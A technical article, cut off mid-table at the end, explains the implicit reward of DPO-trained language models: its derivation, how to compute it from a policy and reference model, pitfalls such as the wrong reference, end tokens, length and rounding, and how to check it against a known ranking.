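# Checking the implicit reward of a preference-trained language model against a known ranking

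## What reward a preference-trained policy implies

Direct preference methods train a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, without first building a separate model to score answers. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A model trained this way still implies a score for every possible answer, called the implicit reward. This score compares the answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this training. Answers score high if training made them more likely and low if it made them less likely. To check the implicit reward against a known ranking, one takes answers whose right order is already settled by a formula, a test or human judgement, and sees whether the implicit reward puts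 them in that order.

In 2026, DPO is still an ordinary part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), an October study of training-data detection, lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three methods a modern recipe typically involves. The open OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 models both have a DPO stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). However, the newest frontier recipes in Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) rely on reinforcement learning and on distilling several specialist models into one.

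### Probabilities, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, including the special token that ends the text. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Real responses can run to hundreds of tokens, and their probabilities are tiny (200 tokens at one half each come to about $10^{-60}$), so in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying.

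These probabilities sum to one over all possible responses to a prompt, so the model is a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model is another such distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or AI annotator has marked as preferred. Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, where the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers the response that explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones to the response that says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

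Such a label has no size. It records which response won and nothing about the distance between them, so getting from a heap of labels to a number for each response takes an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

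$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance of being preferred is 73 per cent, rising to 88 per cent for a lead of 2 and 95 per cent for a lead of 3.

This assumption is stronger than it looks because it places all the responses to a prompt on a single scale. It therefore can't represent a group of annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that annotators split when two responses have nearly equal rewards and rarely disagree when the rewards are far apart. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward on a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference.

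### The best policy for a given reward

Before DPO, the standard procedure had two stages. Developers first fitted an explicit reward model to the preference pairs, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed labels. Then they used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores without letting it wander far from where it began. The second stage maximises

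$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The positive coefficient $\beta$ (beta) is the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and a policy that chases reward freely tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

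Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and beta is 2. A policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 1 and no penalty, for a total of 1. A policy that always answers D has a reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so the penalty is 4.61 and the total is −1.61. The best policy lies between the two.

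Finding it takes a few lines of algebra and no reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, write out the divergence and take $-\beta$ outside:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move into the denominator of the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{m(x,y)}, \qquad m(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

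This is nearly a divergence between $\pi$ and the thing in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over responses. Call its sum

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Putting this back, and compensating for the division, leaves

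$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

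For the four responses the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | exp(reward / 2) | Product | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.495 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.544 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 4.48 | 0.448 | 0.24 |

The products sum to $Z \approx 1.89$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the last column. This policy has an average reward of 1.55 and a divergence penalty of 0.28. The difference, 1.27, equals $\beta \log Z$, as follows from the algebra.

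The resulting policy depends strongly on beta. With the same rewards and reference, a beta of 0.5 would give D about three quarters of the probability. At a beta of 20, the policy would barely change from the reference, and D would go from 0.10 to 0.11.

### Reading the reward back out

DPO rests on running the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Take logarithms of both sides, solve for the reward, and multiply by beta:

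$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, which the two models supply. The second is hopeless to compute for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it contains no $y$. It is the same number for every response to the prompt, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another:

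$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability ratio in the first term. Beta times that logarithm is the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi_\theta$ with trainable parameters $\theta$, it can be written as a difference of log-probabilities:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big].$$

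For the optimal policy in the example, the implicit rewards are −1.27, −0.27, 0.73 and 1.73, which are the true rewards, each lowered by $\beta \log Z = 1.27$. D correctly has the highest implicit reward, even though the policy gives it less probability than B or C.

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, one can substitute the implicit reward for the true one and fit the policy to the labels directly. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

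$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. If training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, and close to 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

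The margin should stop at the right size because annotators don't always choose the better option. If the true difference between D and A is 3 and annotators behave as Bradley and Terry assumed, they choose D about 95 times in 100 and A the other 5. A larger margin lowers the loss on the 95 and raises it on the 5, and the two effects balance at a margin of exactly 3. The size of the difference can therefore be inferred from how often annotators choose each option. If they choose D every time, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the margin depends as much on how long training ran as on how much better D is.

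The log-ratio reward can also be derived without starting from a penalty on divergence. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start with a target policy that training should reach and look for the form of reward that reaches it. They assume that chosen responses come from the reference model and rejected ones from a third policy. They also assume that the reference improves on this third policy in the same direction as the target improves on the reference, meaning that one probability ratio is a power of the other, up to a constant. Under these conditions, they prove that beta times the log-ratio, plus a constant, is the only reward that recovers the target. In a small synthetic test built to satisfy the conditions, DPO converged to the target, and four other preference losses did less well. Real preference data may not satisfy the conditions, so the theorem supports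 the form of the reward better than it supports any particular model's ranking.

### What the log-ratio settles

The policy and the reference together identify reward differences between responses to the same prompt, but they identify absolute reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*).

The reward assigned to any single response therefore depends on a convention. In the simplest version of their analysis, where every response has its own free parameter, Han and colleagues make the rewards on each prompt sum to zero, which would give −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in the example. The log-ratio instead requires the policy's probabilities to sum to one, which gives −1.27, −0.27, 0.73 and 1.73. Under both conventions, D's reward is 1 higher than C's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference gives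 every response some probability, any reward function can be converted to log-ratio form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. The converted reward implies the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

Implicit rewards can misrank responses to different prompts. A second prompt with the same four reference probabilities but true rewards of 10, 11, 12 and 13 would have the same optimal policy as the first, and therefore the same implicit rewards. Its worst response would have a true reward of 10 and an implicit reward of −1.27, while the best response to the first prompt has a true reward of 3 and an implicit reward of 1.73. Sorting the pooled responses by implicit reward would rank the 3 above the 10. The missing term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is larger on prompts where the reference model already does better, so the implicit reward measures improvement over the reference's usual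 standard on that prompt but not how good that standard was.

The scale of the implied reward is also undetermined unless beta is known, though this is a smaller problem. The two sets of probabilities give only the log-ratios, −0.63, −0.13, 0.37 and 0.87. Multiplying these by the beta used in training, 2, restores the reward gaps of 1. Someone who guessed a beta of 1 would report gaps of 0.5 and could not detect the mistake from the probabilities, because true rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with a beta of 1 produce the same policy. The uncertainty can be large in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues used betas from 0.05 to 5 within one experiment. Because beta is always positive, guessing it wrong does not change the order of rewards within a prompt.

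*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by beta in its formula for the optimal policy, while DPO divides the reward by beta. Beta in that formula is therefore the inverse of DPO's.

The same work also points out that, under mild conditions, any two language models define an implicit reward, because the second can always be treated as the optimum reached by training the first on some reward. The log-ratio therefore gives a ranking of any set of responses for any pair of models, even if neither was trained on preferences. Whether that ranking matches the one the preference data were meant to teach depends on how close training came to the optimum. With finite data and a limited class of models, it may not have come close.

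### Why people check it

People already use these rankings in practice, and some uses compound the rankings' errors. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO-trained models label their own new training data. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy, marked the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's, this raised the length-corrected win rate by 8.02 points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.35 for one based on Llama 3. This is decent evidence that the implicit reward ranks a policy's own responses better than chance.

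However, the implicit reward's ranking needed correction, since any errors in it would carry over into the next round's labels. In the first round, its top-ranked responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than its bottom-ranked ones, while a high-quality preference dataset showed almost no such gap. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, tuned until the average gap fell to −21 characters. They also mixed in some of the original preference data, reasoning that the implicit reward only approximates human preference and that relying on it alone could damage what the model had already learned.

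*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward margin between two responses to measure how difficult the pair is, and selects training data from existing pairs by that measure. The paper presents it as an advantage over explicit reward models that the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. This is true by definition, since the reward is computed from the policy, so it holds even when the policy has learned the wrong order.

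Developers also watch the margin to see whether a run is going well. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses widens as intended, but the log-probability of the chosen responses can still drift down. The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin, which can grow if the log-probability of the rejected responses falls faster. Quite different policies can therefore produce a healthy-looking margin curve on the training pairs.

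Christian and colleagues used the implicit reward to find out how two models differ in their values. They treated Llama 3.2 3B as though it had been trained from Gemma 2 2B on some reward, and scored every token the two models share as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The raw log-ratio of the two models' probabilities was very large for some junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. They chose this weighting by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority and checking which candidate score was best at recovering those words. With the weighting, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark.

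## Computing the implicit reward from two models

Scoring a response takes one pass through each of two models and no text generation. One formats the prompt as in training, runs it with the same response tokens through the policy and the reference model, and adds up each model's log-probabilities over the response. Subtracting the reference's total from the policy's and multiplying the difference by beta gives the implicit reward. Several small choices in this procedure can reverse the order of two responses.

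### A worked pair

Two correct answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" are "It is Canberra." and "Canberra." In this example, the annotators liked full sentences, so the known ranking puts "It is Canberra." first. The log-probabilities below are made up, and "end" stands for the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response.

| Response | Token | Policy | Reference | Difference |
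|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | It | −1.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| | is | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Canberra | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| | . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| | end | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| | **Total** | **−2.1** | **−2.9** | **0.8** |
| Single word | Canberra | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| | . | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| | end | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| | **Total** | **−1.6** | **−2.2** | **0.6** |

With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.08 and 0.06, so the full sentence comes first, as it should.

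A chat model reads the prompt inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Every probability in the table depends on that text, so both models should get the same template, the one used in preference training. Small edits to the user's words seem to matter less. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) added quotation marks, stray spaces, random usernames, web links or typing errors to the prompts of chat pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench. None of these edits significantly lowered the two DPO-trained models' average confidence in the better response, though a random username did so for several explicit reward models. The edits didn't change the template, so these results don't show that changing it is safe.

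At each position, one looks up the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. It is safest to tokenize the response once and pass the same tokens to both models, because a tokenizer can merge the end of the prompt with the start of the response. The total excludes the prompt's tokens. Including them would add the same amount to every response to that prompt, which doesn't change how the responses rank by sum but can change how they rank by average.

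*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different stated preferences, leaves beta out of its score because beta doesn't affect the order. But beta is needed to turn the margin into a probability, as Zang and colleagues do. In the worked pair, the margin of 0.02 gives a 50.5 per cent chance of preferring the full sentence, while leaving out beta would give 55 per cent.

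Other ways of scoring the same pair give different answers:

| Score | Full sentence | Single word | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, summed | 0.8 | 0.6 | Full sentence |
| Log-ratio, summed without the end token | 0.7 | 0.9 | Single word |
| Log-ratio, averaged over tokens | 0.16 | 0.20 | Single word |
| Policy log-probability, summed | −2.1 | −1.6 | Single word |
| Policy log-probability, averaged over tokens | −0.42 | −0.53 | Full sentence |

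### Which model is the reference

The right reference model is the one whose probabilities went into the training loss. This is usually the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint where preference training began, not the original pretrained model. Zhou and Li ask for the supervised fine-tuned model, but Zang and colleagues refer to the base model from which the policy was fine-tuned, which a reader could easily take to mean the pretrained model.

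The damage from a substitute is easy to write down. For any other model $\pi_{\text{sub}}$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sub}}(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sub}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The last term is an error that varies from response to response. If the substitute is the pretrained model, the error comes from everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, such as tone and layout. Two responses swap places when the error raises the lower-ranked one relative to the other by more than the gap between their true log-ratios.

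The starting checkpoint is not always the right reference either, because trainers may have used a different one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models against references stronger than the models themselves. On AlpacaEval 2, their Mistral model scored 16.25 with its own starting checkpoint as reference and 20.25 with a later Mistral model. Their Tulu 2 model scored 8.50 before DPO. After DPO, it scored 10.46 with its own starting checkpoint as reference, 11.17 with Llama 3 70B and 7.85 with the later Mistral model. Anyone scoring such a model needs to know which reference its trainers used.

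Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a wrong or missing reference model in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Their benchmark, RewardBench, contains prompts with one response that is verifiably better than another, and it counts how often a model scores the better one higher. When they used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about chance. This is what we would expect from the error term, since two base models can differ more from each other than a policy differs from its own starting point.

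They also scored DPO models with no reference at all, by the policy's probability alone. The comparison covers fourteen models, although its caption says ten. These are seven of them, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | With reference | Without | Change in chat | Change in hard chat | Change in safety | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
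| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

All fourteen models lost overall accuracy with the reference-free score, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points and by 11.6 on average. Their order also changed, with Qwen1.5 7B moving from eleventh place to first. Lambert and colleagues had chosen better responses that were shorter than the worse ones or about as long. Since summed probabilities favour short responses, the benchmark probably overstates the accuracy of the reference-free score, if anything.

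In the Reasoning section, by contrast, dropping the reference model barely lowered the score. Much of that section consists of pairs of correct and buggy code that differ by only a token or two. Length and style are the same on both sides, so the policy's raw probability is a fair basis for comparison.

I suspect the Qwen models were paired with the wrong reference, because removing it improved their chat results so much. Qwen's documentation said that the models were trained with DPO but didn't name the reference. Mixtral's documentation didn't either, but its results fell more than any other model's when its reference was removed, so an undocumented reference is sometimes guessed correctly.

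In 2026 people still use the policy alone when no reference model is available. Zang and colleagues do this by setting the reference probability to 1 for every response. The error term in the formula above then becomes the reference model's actual log-probability, which is usually far larger than any change made by preference training. The result is a likelihood ranking and should be called one.

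### The end-of-sequence token

The implicit reward should include the end token if the training loss did, and omit it otherwise. If the loss included it, leaving it out changes the reward, and in the worked pair this reverses the order. The policy in that example has become less likely to stop after a single word, which is part of what it learned from the annotators' preferences.

The end token can dominate a score. Liu and colleagues compared their DPO-trained Mistral models with the reference model, token by token, on held-out preference data. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end token's probability had fallen the most, by a factor of more than 10,000 on average. Models trained with smaller betas showed larger drops and generally wrote longer outputs.

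A shift of that size cancels if it applies equally to two complete responses, because each contains one end token, but not if one response was cut off by a length limit and has no end token. A factor of 10,000 is 9.2 in log-probability, so the end token alone could put the complete response at a disadvantage of 9.2. Truncated responses should therefore be excluded from the check, or at least compared only with one another.

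A ranking check can also miss extreme token shifts. Liu and colleagues' Tulu 2 model degenerated when trained at a beta of 0.005 and could not produce usable answers for AlpacaEval 2. Its implicit reward still ranked 75.0 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model trained at a beta of 0.1.

### Sums, averages and rounding

The DPO reward is a sum over tokens, and dividing it by the number of tokens produces a score that DPO never fitted to the preferences. The worked pair shows that this division can change the order. The score should be divided by length only if the training loss also divides by length.

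Length affects these totals, which is the reason to consider averaging. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer response nearly always has a lower total under a single model. Subtracting the reference model's total removes that penalty, since log-ratios can be positive or negative, but it doesn't make the score neutral to length. If training raised the log-probability of most tokens slightly, the small gains add up to more in a longer response. Subtracting a length penalty, as Chen and colleagues did, keeps the original reward visible and makes the correction a separate, adjustable step. For a check against a known ranking, I would report the sum first and any length-corrected version beside it.

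Rounding matters because the implicit reward is often a small difference between two large numbers. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only even numbers. A total of −301.3 becomes −302, and a log-ratio computed from two such totals can be off by as much as 2. Converting the models' outputs to 32-bit numbers before taking logarithms and adding them up avoids this. Running the models themselves in 16 bits, as Lambert and colleagues did, still leaves small errors in each token's probability, which matter mainly for near-ties. Scoring the pairs again with a different batch size shows which ones are too close to rank reliably. Another simple test is to load the same checkpoint as both policy and reference, which should make every implicit reward zero, up to rounding.

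### Models trained without a reference

Some preference methods drop the reference model from training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \beta \cdot \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss also asks the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$, which it subtracts from the reward difference before applying the logistic function.

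The reward averages the log-probabilities over tokens because a plain sum would push the model to favour longer responses. When the chosen response is the longer one, its summed log-probability starts out lower, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to put it ahead. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained a Mistral model with the summed log-probability as the reward, its outputs were about twice as long as the DPO version's. The summed version scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.25 for DPO.

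According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), an advantage of SimPO is that its reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation time. This is true of likelihood per token, but it can fail for the likelihood of whole responses of different lengths. In the worked pair, the full sentence has the higher average likelihood per token, but the policy is more likely to produce the single word.

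ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also uses no reference model. It compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. The odds increase with $p$, so ranking responses by odds gives the same order as ranking them by $p$.

A test of whether such a model learned its training preferences should use the score from the model's own loss. A log-ratio against the checkpoint where training began instead measures what training changed. If the starting model already preferred the right response by a wide margin, SimPO's loss on that pair is small from the outset. Training may then hardly change the pair, and the log-ratio margin can be near zero or even negative. If it is negative, the trained model ranks the pair correctly by its own reward but incorrectly by the DPO formula. This can't happen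 with DPO, because every margin starts at zero when training begins from the reference.

Reference-free scores also serve as general-purpose reward models. Zhou and Li tested one called EndoRM, which sums the policy's log-probabilities but gives each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before. The first 50 tokens therefore carry about 97 per cent of the weight, although the benchmark's responses average several hundred tokens or more. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared EndoRM with DPO-trained implicit rewards at picking the best of several answers to mathematics problems. EndoRM did worse with all four base models. With Qwen3 8B, it picked a correct answer 40.5 per cent of the time, against 46.7 per cent for the DPO reward.

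### Reading single tokens and prefixes

The last column of the worked example invites a closer reading. The word "Canberra" contributes 0.9 of the short response's total, so it looks as though the model has learned that this is the good part. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) gives this reading a theoretical basis. It treats each token as a separate action, taken in a state $s_t$ that consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. For the optimal policy, the score of a token $y_t$ is then

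$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Here $r(s_t,y_t)$ is the reward for that token, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of the state, which measures how much reward is still to come. A token's score is therefore its own reward plus the change in value it causes. If the only reward arrives at the end of the response, every earlier token's score is just the change in value, so a plain word can score well because good answers tend to follow it.

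Summing the token scores cancels the intermediate values. *2D-DPO* (2024) finds that the total reward equals this sum plus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt before any response. $V^*(s_0)$ is the prompt-only term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO. Stopping the sum early gives a score for a prefix, the part of a response written so far. If the reward comes only at the end, that score is the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt.

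Comparing two models' log-probabilities token by token requires a shared tokenizer. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 split text differently, so when Liu and colleagues paired them, they could compare only the totals for whole responses, though DPO still improved the model they trained.

Gao and colleagues raise a more serious objection about training. They argue that the loss constrains only the total for a whole response, while token and prefix scores depend on how that total is divided. In the worked example, moving 0.3 from "Canberra" to "It" would leave the full sentence's total at 0.8 and the loss on the pair unchanged. The division may therefore reflect formatting or other features that happen to go with success. This is consistent with the theory, in which correct totals for every possible response would also determine the token probabilities, because a model's probabilities for whole responses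 determine its probabilities for each next token. But real training data cover a tiny share of the possible responses and leave much of the division undetermined.

To test this, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems and gave them two jobs. One was to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete answers. The other, on a benchmark called ProcessBench, was to find where a solution goes wrong, measured by an F1 score. They compared DPO rewards with their own method, which keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix. Its prefix score is

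$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the model that supplies the reward. Training pushes this average up at every prefix of a correct solution and down at every prefix of an incorrect one. Averaging over length is legitimate here because the loss does it too.

| Base model | Best answer, DPO | Best answer, prefix-trained | ProcessBench, DPO | ProcessBench, prefix-trained |
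|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The two methods perform similarly at ranking complete answers and differ more at locating errors, as the argument implies. However, the ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training solutions, while the complete answers came from the same model as the training data. Some of the gap may therefore come from the change in format rather than the use of partial responses. The gap is also much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the other three.

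How the response is divided also affects the results. For ProcessBench, Gao and colleagues summed the log-ratios over only the current step, because this gave the implicit reward models consistently higher F1 scores than summing from the start of the response. They also varied the weight given to early and late prefixes in training. With Qwen3 0.6B, extra weight on late prefixes raised best-answer accuracy on one mathematics benchmark from 45.2 to 46.5 but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Extra weight on early prefixes lowered the accuracy to 43.1 and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1.

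## Choosing a known ranking and scoring agreement with it

Once each response has an implicit reward, the check also requires an order of the responses that doesn't depend on the policy and a measure of how closely the implicit reward follows that order.

### Where the order comes from

A formula or program gives the most dependable order, because anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a model to score camera images of a robot arm and compared its scores with a simulator's reward formulas, which use information a camera can't supply directly. For text, a program can check an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use such programs in one part of their benchmark, where they compare one response that follows the instruction with three that don't. A response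 can avoid the letter u and still be useless, so they also read every example to confirm that following the instruction hadn't spoiled the answer.

Another way to get a known order is to make the worse item by damaging the better one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, did this with generated videos, for example by cutting a video into six segments and shuffling them. These pairs don't need labelling, but someone has to confirm that people notice the damage. Human raters agreed with the intended order on 347 of 360 pairs (96 per cent), but on only 84 per cent of the pairs where the worse video came from a shortened generation process.

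A correctness verifier compares a response with a reference answer, as *VerifyBench* (2025) does, or runs a program against tests. This works well in mathematics and code. But a verifier that only marks responses right or wrong doesn't rank the responses within either group, so a clear proof and a lucky guess count the same. The software that extracts the final answer also makes mistakes, so Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand.

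A gold reward model is an explicit reward model whose scores the experimenter treats as the truth. It can score any response, gives the size of each difference and ranks responses consistently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as its gold model, in place of human preference. However, the gold model has its own errors, and the check scores a policy that reproduces them as fully correct. This doesn't matter in experiments that plant a reward to test whether the check recovers it, but it weakens any conclusion about what people want.

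Human labels measure people's preferences directly, but they also reflect everything else that sways a choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the response feature most strongly associated with people's ratings was length, which the survey of their priorities hadn't asked about. A majority vote removes some of the stray errors, but not a preference for long answers that the annotators share. If three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

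The majority choice also doesn't show how close the vote was. Recording the share of raters on each side keeps this information, and under the Bradley–Terry model the log odds from those shares estimate the reward difference. In *EZCAM* (2026), 37 people compared 60 pairs of images whose aesthetic quality a model had scored. Those who picked a side agreed with the model 79 per cent of the time when the score gap was moderate and 93 to 97 per cent of the time when it was larger. A policy that disagrees with a narrow majority therefore makes a smaller error than one that disagrees with a near-unanimous vote.

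Estimating preference shares precisely takes many raters. A split of 28 to 9 implies a reward difference of about 1.1, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.1. Raters also need the option of marking a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters see two options as tied but must pick one, a reward model fitted to their choices misestimates the strength of preference.

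### Four measures of agreement

Suppose the known ranking puts five responses in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the implicit reward makes two errors.

| Response | Known rank | Implicit reward | Implicit rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
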